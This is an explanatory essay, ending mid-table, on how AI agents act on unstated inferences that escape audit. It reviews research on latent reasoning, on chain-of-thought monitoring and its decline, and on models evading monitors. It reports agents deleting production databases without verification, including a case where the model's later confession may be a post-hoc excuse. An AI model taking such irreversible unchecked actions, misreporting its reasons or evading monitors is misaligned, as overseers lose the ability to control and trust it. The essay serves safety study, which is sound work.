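# How unstated conclusions steer AI agents and escape audit

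## What is a latent conclusion, and when does it count as a cause?

A latent conclusion is a proposition that an AI agent has inferred, has not stated, and uses in what it writes or does next. For example, an agent might infer that a file is obsolete and delete it without writing down why. If the inference was wrong, people have little chance of catching it before the deletion and may struggle to find it afterwards, because the agent left no written trace of it. The term is not established, and relevant research uses other names. That research covers reasoning without text, whether a model's written reasoning matches what actually produced its answer, how to read the internal states of neural networks, and how to keep records of what agents do.

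### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program trained to predict text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how such a model works. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a series of computations called layers. Each layer updates the vector, first by adding information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, then by passing it through a further neural network. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks a likely one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

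Information in this design flows only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. A result computed in the upper layers can return to the lower layers for more processing only through a written token. This is one reason models often do better when they write out intermediate steps. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, treats this extra depth of computation, the meaning of the steps, and the path of the hidden states as three separate things.

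The text a model produces before its answer or action is its written reasoning, also called chain of thought. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes it as the "thinking" text of an AI system. People can read it, which makes it attractive to anyone supervising the model, but nothing about how the model works guarantees that the text includes all the information in the hidden states.

An agent runs the model in a loop. Software gives the model a goal and whatever it can observe, and the model writes some reasoning and requests a tool, such as a command or a search. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A single turn of OpenAI's coding agent can include hundreds of tool calls, according to the company's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. At each call, the model can infer something without writing it down.

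### Three tests

In an invented example, a company asks a maintenance agent to free up disk space. The agent lists the databases it can reach, sees that the largest is on a host called "orders-test-02", and infers from the name that the database is a disposable test copy. It never states this inference. It writes only that the disk is 94% full, that this database is the largest item on it, and that removing it will bring usage below the limit. All three statements are true. The agent then deletes the database, which held the company's live orders. Someone had moved them to an old test machine a year earlier, and nobody had renamed the machine.

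The proposition "this database is a disposable test copy" is a latent conclusion if it passes three tests:

1. The agent inferred it, and the input did not supply it.
2. Neither the proposition nor a statement that plainly entails it appears in the text before the action.
3. Changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes what the agent writes or does next.

The first test separates the conclusion from the evidence for it. The host name was in the input, but no line of the input described the database as disposable. The test also separates the conclusion from general knowledge. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes attitudes that are active from those that are stored and could be activated. In a neural network, the active ones would be in the hidden states and the stored ones in the weights, the numbers fixed by training. A model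 may have stored the generalization that machines with "test" in their names usually hold disposable data, but it has to judge during the run whether this particular database is disposable.

The word "plainly" leaves some room for argument in the second test. If the agent had written "nothing on this host is live", it would have stated its conclusion plainly. "Safe to remove" is a harder case, because a reader would learn that the agent judged the deletion harmless, but not whether it was relying on a backup, an expiry date or the host name. The agent would then have stated one conclusion and kept another latent.

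The third test is whether the conclusion is a cause, meaning that changing it would change the later text or actions. Many inferences fail this test. If the agent's instructions on disk space were so strict that it would have deleted the largest database whatever it held, its inference about test copies had no effect on the deletion. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, give similar real cases, in which a model had relevant information that did not determine its action. They put an open-weight model into a small maze drawn in text, with a key, a locked door and a goal, and asked it in separate runs about its surroundings. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but went that way anyway when choosing its move.

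One way to test the database agent is to rename the host and run the task again. If the agent now spares the database, the name made a difference, but this doesn't show that the agent had concluded the database was disposable. Training might have left the model with a habit of deleting things labelled "test", with no intermediate state about disposability, and the result would be the same. Other behavior can help distinguish the two explanations. An agent that has concluded the database is disposable should also skip the backup and call the database a test copy in its final report. It should also be able to reach the same conclusion from different evidence, such as tables full of made-up customers. A more direct test is to keep the name and overwrite the hidden state that carries the conclusion. Researchers call this kind of change an intervention.

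### Evaluation and audit

Two kinds of checks could have prevented the loss of the company's orders, or at least explained it. In an evaluation, the agent checks a conclusion against evidence before relying on it. Here, that would have taken a single query to the company's inventory of machines. In an audit, an outsider has to find the conclusion in the stored record of the run (the audit trail) and then test it. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, use "audit" more narrowly to mean examining a model before its release, and treat monitoring during operation and investigation after an incident as separate tasks. All of these are harder when a conclusion is unstated.

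Evaluation requires a check, but an audit requires a statement of the conclusion, or at least a trace from which someone can reconstruct it.

| | Checked before the deletion | Not checked |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated** | The agent writes that the database looks like a test copy, queries the inventory, learns that it is live and stops. | The agent writes that the database looks like a test copy and deletes it. A reviewer can find the false premise, and someone reading along could have blocked the deletion. |
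| **Unstated** | The agent queries the inventory without explaining why, learns that the database is live and stops. A reviewer sees the query and has to guess what prompted it. | The agent deletes the database. The log holds true statements about disk space and no premise to correct. |

The bottom right cell matters most because it removes both chances of catching the error, though the table gives no reason to think it is the most common. After the accident, an engineer who reads the log will probably conclude that the rules on disk space were too aggressive and tighten those. The assumption about host names would remain and could affect the next task.

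A stated conclusion can still go unchecked, as the top right cell shows. But stating it probably makes a check more likely, because the written sentence becomes part of the input to every later step, where the model can compare it with new evidence.

Supervisors often read an agent's written reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends this kind of monitoring, while granting that it misses some misbehaviour. The database agent has no such intent, so even a monitor that detected bad intent perfectly would pass its transcript.

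### An omitted input, a lie and an excuse

Three other things can look like a latent conclusion in a log. One is an omitted input. Suppose the ticket had included a six o'clock deadline, and the agent cut corners to meet it without mentioning the deadline in its written reasoning. A reviewer could still find the deadline in the ticket and ask whether it mattered, but couldn't do the same for a conclusion that the agent formed itself and never wrote down.

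A lie is different because it requires a false assertion, or at least a misleading one, from someone who knows better. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that an agent with no beliefs cannot really mislead anyone. The database agent did not mislead anyone on purpose. It wrote three true sentences and held a false belief, if it held any belief at all. The three tests do not depend on motive, so the categories can overlap. An agent that infers its user will not check the results, and fakes them for that reason, has both lied and acted on a latent conclusion.

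A reason invented afterwards is the hardest of these to tell apart, as an accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, shows. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was supposed to be doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes the founder as saying that the deletion took a single call to the company's cloud provider. When asked about it later, the model wrote that it had guessed and had skipped verification, according to Jacobs in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. According to Pignati in *The 9-Second Post-Mortem*, the guess was that the deletion would affect only staging.

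This may be a real case of the invented example, but the confession is poor evidence for it. The model wrote it after the deletion, in reply to a question, with the disaster already described in its input. "I assumed it was only staging" is a plausible explanation for such an accident, and a model that predicts text well could write it whether or not it had made any such inference before the deletion. To establish a latent conclusion, an investigator would need the text the agent had written before the call, and either its hidden states from that point or replays of the same moment with the relevant facts altered.

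### Does a network conclude anything?

Some will object that all of this takes a figure of speech literally. A network multiplies numbers and outputs probabilities, so saying that it "concluded" something means only that it acts as if it had. The classic statement of this objection is *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022). Saying that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park is harmless, because nobody is fooled. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of talking the intentional stance, which means treating a thing as a rational agent in order to predict what it will do. Language models are so fluent that people forget they are taking this stance. In Shanahan's view, a bare model may contain knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but it does not really know anything, "because all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction".

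Herrmann and Levinstein think the argument confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. A network trained to predict text might likewise come to represent which statements are true. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, go further, arguing that language models already satisfy key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation.

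Shanahan's objection to attributing beliefs applies to the bare model and the simple chatbot, which have no access to a world they could check their words against. He thinks it makes sense to ask whether a larger system has beliefs, and he does not rule out that one built on a language model could. The database agent can at least query an inventory and get an answer that contradicts it. It is doubtful that this is enough for belief in the full human sense, but the definition of a latent conclusion does not require that. Chalmers proposes "generalized" attitudes for such purposes. These require no mind, so even a thermostat can represent the temperature and have a goal. Elsewhere, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the models people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs.

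Setting aside questions about minds answers only part of the objection. It is still unclear whether anything inside the network corresponds to "this database is a disposable test copy" or whether that sentence is only an observer's convenient summary of the behaviour. The two possibilities call for different evidence.

Behaviour alone can support the weaker, "as if" description. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models on screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked the model 16 different questions about each case, some calling for a probability and some for a decision. From one group of answers they inferred a single number, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions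 put outcomes in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable. The "as if" description is therefore useful for predicting answers that the observer has not yet seen. But Smolin and Wilder point out that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. Their tests also involved single decisions, not an agent's long sequence of actions.

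For the best models, the answer to one direct question about probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This suggests that a capable model could often report the belief it acts on if someone asked, which nobody did in the database case.

On the stronger description, an internal state carries the conclusion and drives what follows. Chalmers finds two ideas behind most theories of what a state represents: the information it carries about the world and how the system uses it. Researchers usually look for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some fact from hidden states. A successful probe is not enough to establish the stronger description. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the general point that people can learn about the world from information stored in a model without the model itself being in a state of knowledge.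 Probes can also pick up something other than the intended fact. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true, with over 80% accuracy on common facts, but whose accuracy fell to between 40 and 60% once the test included negated sentences. They say a belief-like state should be accurate where the model should know the answer, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used in producing the output.

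Use is the requirement that bears most directly on causation. Chalmers describes a network trained to play Othello, in which a probe could read from the hidden states which squares held black tiles and which held white. When researchers changed the state for one square from black to white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Editing a readable state does not always give such control. Okcu and colleagues could predict fairly well, from hidden states near the end of a stretch of reasoning, how settled the model's choice of move was. Yet pushing those states towards a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. They conclude only that their edits failed to control the action, not that the model ignores the information. Also, because they had predicted how settled the choice was, rather than which move it favoured,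 the failure is weak evidence that the information goes unused.

The stronger description fits the database agent only if it has a hidden state that distinguishes disposable databases from live ones before the deletion and before any text does. That state would have to respond to made-up customer records as well as host names, and stay the same when the input is reworded. Replacing it with the state for "live", without changing the input or the written reasoning, should make the agent hold back or take a backup, while a random edit of equal size should not. A company that rents its model over the internet usually cannot run that experiment, because it has no access to the hidden states. It can replay the task with a different host name or an added inventory entry. The results may be enough to justify a rule that the agent must check before deleting anything, but they cannot rule out that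 the agent acted from habit without reaching a conclusion.

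## Can a model reach a conclusion without writing it down?

A latent conclusion can exist only if a language model can draw an inference in its hidden states, without writing out the steps. The database agent's behaviour doesn't show whether models do this, because the agent might have deleted the machine labelled "test" out of habit. Researchers run a cleaner test by asking a question that the model can answer only by combining facts, and making it answer immediately.

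### Two-hop questions

"Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" is a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his wife. A model that reasons in text writes Lennon's name before it answers, but a model that has to answer immediately can't. If it still works out that the performer was Lennon and uses that to reach Ono, it has formed a small latent conclusion.

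A correct answer doesn't prove that the model reached an unwritten conclusion along the way. Plenty of web pages mention "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together, so the model may have memorised the connection. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled this out by inventing the facts. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They made up 693 such pairs of facts and trained four models on them: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. For 450 of the pairs, the training material also included the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts in training and were then tested on the combined question.

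All four models could recite the individual facts, and they did well on the combined question when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they couldn't. In Llama and Qwen, where the researchers could inspect the probabilities, the correct city was hardly more likely than a city taken from another question.

One possible reason is the order of the layers in which the model stores the facts. A model has to identify Hay before it can look up Hay's birthplace. If it stores the marriage in layer 20 and the birthplace in layer 10, it identifies Hay too late to use the layer that stores the birthplace. But this ordering should cause failures on only about half the questions. Balesni and colleagues also forced Llama to learn the marriages in its lower layers and the birthplaces in higher ones, and it still couldn't combine them. Training one layer's hidden state to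 represent the missing person did not help either.

Llama did better when the two facts appeared together. It answered some questions that required both facts after training on documents that contained both, and also when both were in the prompt among facts about ten other couples. The result with shared documents is less conclusive, because a model trained on documents containing both "Russ" and "Showing" may learn to associate them directly.

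The clearest success came when the model had to combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers trained Llama on the claim that Scala is the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, a fictional person, and then asked who created her favourite language. The answer is Martin Odersky, but no training document connected him with Nadia. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It correctly answered roughly 20% of the combined questions without writing anything first, which memory alone cannot explain.

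Balesni and colleagues do not know why a single real fact makes such a difference. They suspect that when all the facts were invented, the model learned to produce the word "Hay" but could not use it to look up the next fact. They also warn that trivia is an imperfect stand-in for the reasoning that matters in safety, where most of the relevant facts may already be in the prompt. The database agent had most of the facts it needed in its prompt, so its inference was probably easier than the ones Llama got wrong.

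### Filler with no content

To look for heavier computation than two-hop reasoning, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, inserted filler text after each question, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or a list of animals, and then made the model answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it held no information about any particular answer. But a model computes hidden states for filler tokens as it does for any others, and later tokens can draw on those states through attention. If filler raises accuracy, it has helped with computation that nobody could follow by reading the text.

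The July 2026 study used 13 models and three tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers, evaluating expressions with five to seven nested operations, and counting the variables in a piece of code. The counting task was too easy for filler to matter for most of the models, so the comparison of all 13 covers only the other two tasks. Baherwani and colleagues reported a largest gain of 13 percentage points. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models, with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler.

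| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | With filler | Multiplication, no filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6's apparent 30-point gain on the nested arithmetic is unreliable. The model ignored its instructions and wrote out its working in about 90% of its outputs. The researchers discarded those outputs, which probably left them with the easier problems. With Opus 4.5, they could stop the model from writing out its working by writing the start of the answer themselves, but the newer model's interface did not allow this.

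The choice of filler mattered too. Counting did not improve Qwen3-235B's multiplication when the prompt included ten worked examples, but some other sequences did. A larger Qwen model's multiplication score fell from 90.6% to nearly zero after a list of animals, because it began producing long, irrelevant output instead of short answers. In another experiment, filler helped Claude Opus 4.5 follow a hidden rule about its answers without making its multiplication worse.

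To find out what the filler was doing, the researchers examined Qwen3-235B on the counting task, where animal names helped a lot and Fibonacci numbers only a little. They replaced the hidden states of the Fibonacci numbers with those of the animal names, a technique called patching. Patching at layers up to 30, out of 94, recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy, while patching from layer 70 upwards recovered none. The recovery at the lowest layers is not very surprising, because overwriting a word's hidden state there is close to replacing the word. The decline at higher layers is more informative, because it suggests that the useful information in the filler had already passed to later tokens by layer 70.

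Probes gave similar results. A probe at layer 75, given the hidden states averaged over the animal names, picked the correct answer 70% of the time, compared with about 55% for Fibonacci numbers, 56% with no filler and 20% by guessing. The filler's hidden states contained information about the answer, though Baherwani and colleagues point out that the model may not have used it.

Another of their checks suggests that the model doesn't always work on the problem in the filler. On multiplication without worked examples, counting raised Qwen's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When the researchers blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. The blocked tokens had no access to the numbers, so the model cannot have been multiplying in them. Filler may sometimes help just by changing the positions of tokens or how attention spreads over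 them. The gains are also small compared with those from written reasoning, and the tasks are artificial. The study is good evidence that useless-looking text can improve an answer, but weaker evidence of hidden step-by-step work.

### How many steps fit between written tokens

Filler lets a model do more computation in parallel, but it does not allow a longer chain of dependent steps. If each step needs the result of the one before and takes at least one layer, a model with *L* layers can complete at most *L* steps before it writes a token. Only a written token can return a result to the bottom layer, so writing *n* tokens along the way raises the limit to (*n* + 1) × *L*. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so it can take at most 32 dependent steps before writing anything, or 3,232 if it first writes 100 tokens. The practical limits are lower because one lookup can take several layers.

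Filler tokens don't raise this limit, because the experimenter chose them in advance and they carry no result from the model's later layers back to its earlier ones. A longer prompt doesn't raise it either. Some experimental models avoid the limit by feeding their hidden states back in as input instead of writing tokens.

The ceiling applies to steps that depend on each other, and a hard problem may have few such steps. Adding ten numbers one at a time takes nine steps, but adding them in pairs, in parallel, takes four rounds. A model may also have memorised an intermediate result that a person would have to derive. Balesni and colleagues note that nobody knows how much the theoretical limits matter in practice for models with more than a hundred layers.

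Tomek Korbak, an author of the two-hop study, is also a lead author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which argues from this limit that reading a model's reasoning can help people supervise it. The most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, probably require long planning, which needs a working memory. For a model of the usual design, that memory is written text. Models learned to write from human language, so by default people can understand what they write. Someone who reads the reasoning should therefore see at least part of any sufficiently difficult plan.

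Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud, and distinguish it from the propensity to do so. A model may write out easy steps because training made that usual, even though it doesn't need to. They also concede that a model might write down only the harmless parts of a hard plan, and that some dangerous actions need little reasoning. The database agent's action was one of these. Inferring "disposable" from a host name takes a step or two, far below any limit on unwritten reasoning, so only propensity could have led the agent to write the premise down.

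### Forty minutes of work, unwritten

The harder the problems a model can solve without writing, the less protection its need to write offers. AISI tested this with mathematics problems that models had to solve without written working. Its report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to a Chinese news article on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best of the earlier models AISI had tested reached about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not of how long the models took.

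*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* supports the same conclusion, with wider margins. It estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning. The estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all of the test problems, which left few hard enough to show where it fails. The same team's earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028, and it expected 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

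These results are consistent with the layer limit, which follows from the network's design. They also don't show that Astra takes 40 minutes' worth of human steps in sequence. A student spends much of that time on false starts and writing things down, and a model might recognise the type of problem at once or try several approaches in parallel. But recall and parallel work may not account for all of the improvement, because Astra also did much better on tasks designed to need serial reasoning, including chains of several lookups.

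OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to some changes in architecture and to lower perplexity, a sign of more accurate text prediction. Developers try to improve prediction anyway, so models may keep getting better at unwritten reasoning even if nobody aims for it.

The necessity argument still holds, then, but for fewer tasks. The paper that made the argument predicted that fewer tasks would force models to write as they became capable of more complex reasoning internally. An agent could therefore leave more unstated. Earlier models could already jump from a host name to a guess about a database. A model like Astra might combine a dozen clues from different files to diagnose why a system is failing, then begin the repair without stating the diagnosis.

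All of these tests measure what a model can do when it is prevented from writing, so they cannot show how often a model that is free to write leaves such work out.

### The dispute over Astra

In Astra's system card, the technical report released with the model, OpenAI described "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use Astra's written reasoning, according to the technology news site The Stack. At most output lengths, Astra scored significantly lower on this than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

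People disagree about how alarming this is. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. It has seen no evidence of the model hiding reasoning in ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously and is still investigating.

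Korbak, who was then on OpenAI's technical staff, was more worried. In a post quoted by The Stack, he called monitoring of written reasoning a core part of the company's safety strategy that "has no good substitute now". Nobody in the dispute denies that monitoring is getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes several properties relevant to monitoring as weakening, and by November OpenAI itself was predicting that models would become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grew more intelligent. The two sides disagree about how much reassurance to take from Astra's better conduct and from the artificial conditions of the tests.

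OpenAI's reassurances offer little comfort about conclusions that a model reaches without writing them down. Assuming that a database is disposable fits the description "tasks that need little reasoning." Better conduct would not help much either, since the database agent had no bad intent. Failing to find a hidden code is modest evidence that none exists, because a good one would look like ordinary text.

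### When the written words matter

Written reasoning can still influence a model's answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tested whether the content of the reasoning matters. They trained small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Some runs used worked examples, and others used reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer. They then took a model's answer, replaced the reasoning before it with a different trace, and measured how much less probable the answer became.

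In the runs trained with reinforcement learning, swapping the trace lowered the answer's probability by about 0.9 for Qwen, 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama and 0.3 to 0.5 for Gemma. Every difference was statistically significant, though the drop was only 0.05 in one Gemma run trained on worked examples. The swapped trace still gave the models text to compute over, so the drop probably came from losing what the original words said, rather than from lost computation alone.

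This is evidence against the view that written reasoning doesn't affect the answer, but it is limited as evidence about agents. The models were tiny and the problems were hard for them, and the necessity argument predicts that writing matters most when problems are hard for the model. A swapped trace may also mislead a model that could have answered correctly with no trace at all. And text can affect an answer while leaving out something else that affects it. If someone replaced the database agent's three sentences about disk space with sentences about a network fault, the agent would probably do something different, yet its assumption about the host name would still be missing from the original text.

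People may also be unable to read what a model writes. Sullivan and Koller's main result is a proof that when training rewards only the answer, the reasoning can drift arbitrarily far from human language without any loss of reward, because such training puts no direct pressure on the reasoning. Training on a fixed set of examples keeps the drift within a finite bound. The proof doesn't show that drift must happen in a given run. In their experiments, other models had more trouble following the reasoning of Llama and Gemma after reinforcement learning than after training on examples. There was almost no such difference for Qwen, which could already do much of the task. So a model could depend heavily on its written reasoning and still write a conclusion in a form no reader would recognise.

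### Is reasoning latent by default?

Wang goes beyond the claim that some conclusions go unwritten, and proposes that researchers treat the hidden states as the main place where reasoning happens and the written text as a partial view of it. There are two rival views. One is that reasoning happens mainly through the written steps. The other is that extra computation is what helps, whether it takes the form of sentences, searches or filler.

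The three views predict different experimental results. If the answer depends on the written steps, changing one of them should change the answer, and replacing them with the same amount of empty text should remove the benefit. If the benefit comes from the extra computation, empty text should work nearly as well. If the reasoning happens in the hidden states, they should often settle on a result before it appears in the text, and overwriting them should change the answer even when the text is incomplete or absent.

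Wang finds some support for each view. Experiments with filler support the computation view, and systems that force the answer to follow from an explicit written plan support the written-steps view. For the hidden-state view, Wang cites probes that stayed accurate when a model's output was biased or manipulated, and others that predicted, before the model had finished writing its reasoning, whether its answer would be right. The more important evidence comes from interventions in which researchers adjusted a few internal features and improved a model's reasoning without asking it to write any steps. Few of these studies kept the amount of computation equal, so Wang calls the hidden-state view a default working hypothesis, not a settled result.

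The effects of text and hidden states are hard to separate because written words can influence a model only by changing its hidden states, so almost any effect of the text is also an effect on hidden states. Wang keeps the thesis open to refutation by specifying that repeated experiments would count against it if, with equal computation, editing the text changed the outcome more than comparable edits to hidden states did. Sullivan and Koller showed that swapping traces can have a strong effect, but they did not compare it with the effect of editing hidden states.

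Whichever side is right, Llama's answers about Nadia's favourite language show that a model can combine facts internally, even if it relies mostly on written steps for harder problems. Wang also allows that the text becomes important again when a task forces a model to write out its intermediate results, as with tool plans that someone can inspect. This partly applies to agents, because the results of an agent's tool calls appear in the text, though its inferences from them need not.

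## How does an unstated conclusion change what the model writes and does next?

A conclusion that forms in a model's hidden states matters only if it affects the words the model writes later. The database agent would infer "disposable test copy" while processing the host name, but the deletion might come hundreds of tokens later, after three sentences about disk space. Attention lets the model use the earlier inference when it writes the deletion.

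### From a host name to a tool call

Suppose a command's output includes the name "orders-test-02". As the model processes the last token of the name, its lower layers combine the parts of the name with the surrounding text. By some middle layer, the hidden state at that token may encode something like "disposable test copy", although the text never uses those words.

At each layer the model also computes two more vectors from every token's hidden state, a key and a value. The key determines how strongly later tokens will draw on this one, and the value holds the information they will get. When the model processes a later token, it computes a query there and compares it with all the earlier keys. For a query *q*, keys *k*₁ to *k*ₙ of *d* numbers each, and values *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the weight on token *j* is

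*a*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*)

The model multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. It then multiplies the total by a set of fixed weights and adds the result to the later token's hidden state. Real models do this many times in parallel in every layer. The software stores the keys and values instead of recomputing them, so whatever the model worked out at the host name stays available as long as the name stays in its input. Because of the layer limit, a conclusion that forms in layer 20 can reach later tokens only in layers above 20.

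When the agent chooses a tool, the model's last layer gives every possible next token a score, and the model turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Suppose only two continuations are likely, a call that deletes the database and a more careful call that looks up its owner. If the score for deletion is 2.44 below the other, deletion has a probability of 0.08. If the information from the host name raises the deletion score by 2.85, the probability becomes 0.60. The software then samples one of the two calls and runs it, so the database has a 60% chance of being deleted.

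Before the call, the same information can make the model more likely to write "Removing it will bring usage below the limit" and less likely to write "I should find out who owns this."

An arithmetic example suggests how such a conclusion can guide the text without appearing in it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes (4 + 5) * 3 with 27. By default, the part of the network that handled "4 + 5" pushed the model to write "9", but when the context showed that a multiplication was still to come, it passed the 9 on to that step. An agent whose next output has to be a tool call may similarly use "disposable" without writing it, though nobody has traced that case.

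### Patching and steering

Researchers intervene on hidden states in two main ways. One is activation patching, which Baherwani and colleagues used on filler text. An engineer would run the database agent twice, once with "orders-test-02" and once with "orders-live-02", and save the hidden state at the end of the name in the "live" run. The engineer would then write it over the state at the same position in the "test" run and let the agent continue. If the agent now spares the database, something in the copied state made the difference. The model produced that state itself, so the state can occur in practice. But the patch carries over everything in the state, including the mere fact that the name contained "live".

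The other main method, steering, adds a chosen vector to the hidden state:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *v* is a direction that represents a concept, and *α* sets the strength of the push. A negative *α* inhibits the concept. Researchers get *v* from the weights of a probe, from the difference between hidden states on two contrasting prompts, or from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder breaks hidden states down into many directions called features, many of which match concepts a person would recognise. Steering can be narrower than patching because it targets one concept and leaves the rest of the state in place. But the researcher has to choose the strength, and a strong enough push creates a state that would never occur in normal use.

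### Texas and a rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". Neither the prompt nor the answer mentions Texas. To find out whether the model had used "Texas" to reach the answer, they trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the network, with 30 million features, and drew a graph of which features influenced which others on this prompt. In the graph, "Dallas" led to "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" led to "Austin". Another path led from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas".

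A graph of the stand-in is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in the real model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the ones for naming a capital mostly unchanged, and the model wrote the capitals of other states. The researchers then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features, which they had found using the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas".

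This meets all three tests for a latent conclusion. The model inferred "Texas" from "Dallas", did not write it, and gave a different answer when researchers changed that inference. The conclusion is small and harmless, but it shows more directly than Llama's answers about Nadia's favourite language how a hidden state affects output.

An intermediate state can also affect text several words later. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit", two candidates for the rhyme, were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both and added a "green" feature from another poem. Doing this at the line break changed the final word, but doing it at other tokens had no effect.

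The planned word also shaped the words leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the middle of the line changed to suit "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. In a couplet that opened with the moon's "gentle light", Haiku originally ended the second line with "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. In another poem, injecting "rabbit" produced "a timid hare", so the features probably represented a meaning as well as a particular word.

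A planned rhyme is closer to an intention than to a belief about the world, but an unstated conclusion would have to steer the database agent in the same way. Something forms at one token, stays out of the text, and steers a whole line that reads naturally. A person reading the carrot couplet word by word would not know that the model chose the ending first.

Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from the cases that worked. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found features for planned words in about half the poems. They also treated the attention weights as fixed, so the graphs cannot explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. In one of their own examples, about opposites in French, a crucial step seemed to work by changing those weights, a change the method could not detect.

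In February 2026, Anthropic described using such graphs, along with sparse autoencoder features, as practical tools in its pre-release safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

### How much of the effect goes through the conclusion?

Replacing Texas with California shows that the intermediate step can control the answer. It doesn't show how much that step normally contributes, because the model also had a shortcut to the answer. The same question applies to the database agent, since the word "test" might lead it to delete data through the conclusion or through habit alone. Statisticians separate such routes with mediation analysis, which here needs three measurements. The numbers given for them are invented.

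| Host name | State carrying the conclusion | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "test" | Left alone | 0.60 |
| Neutral | Left alone | 0.08 |
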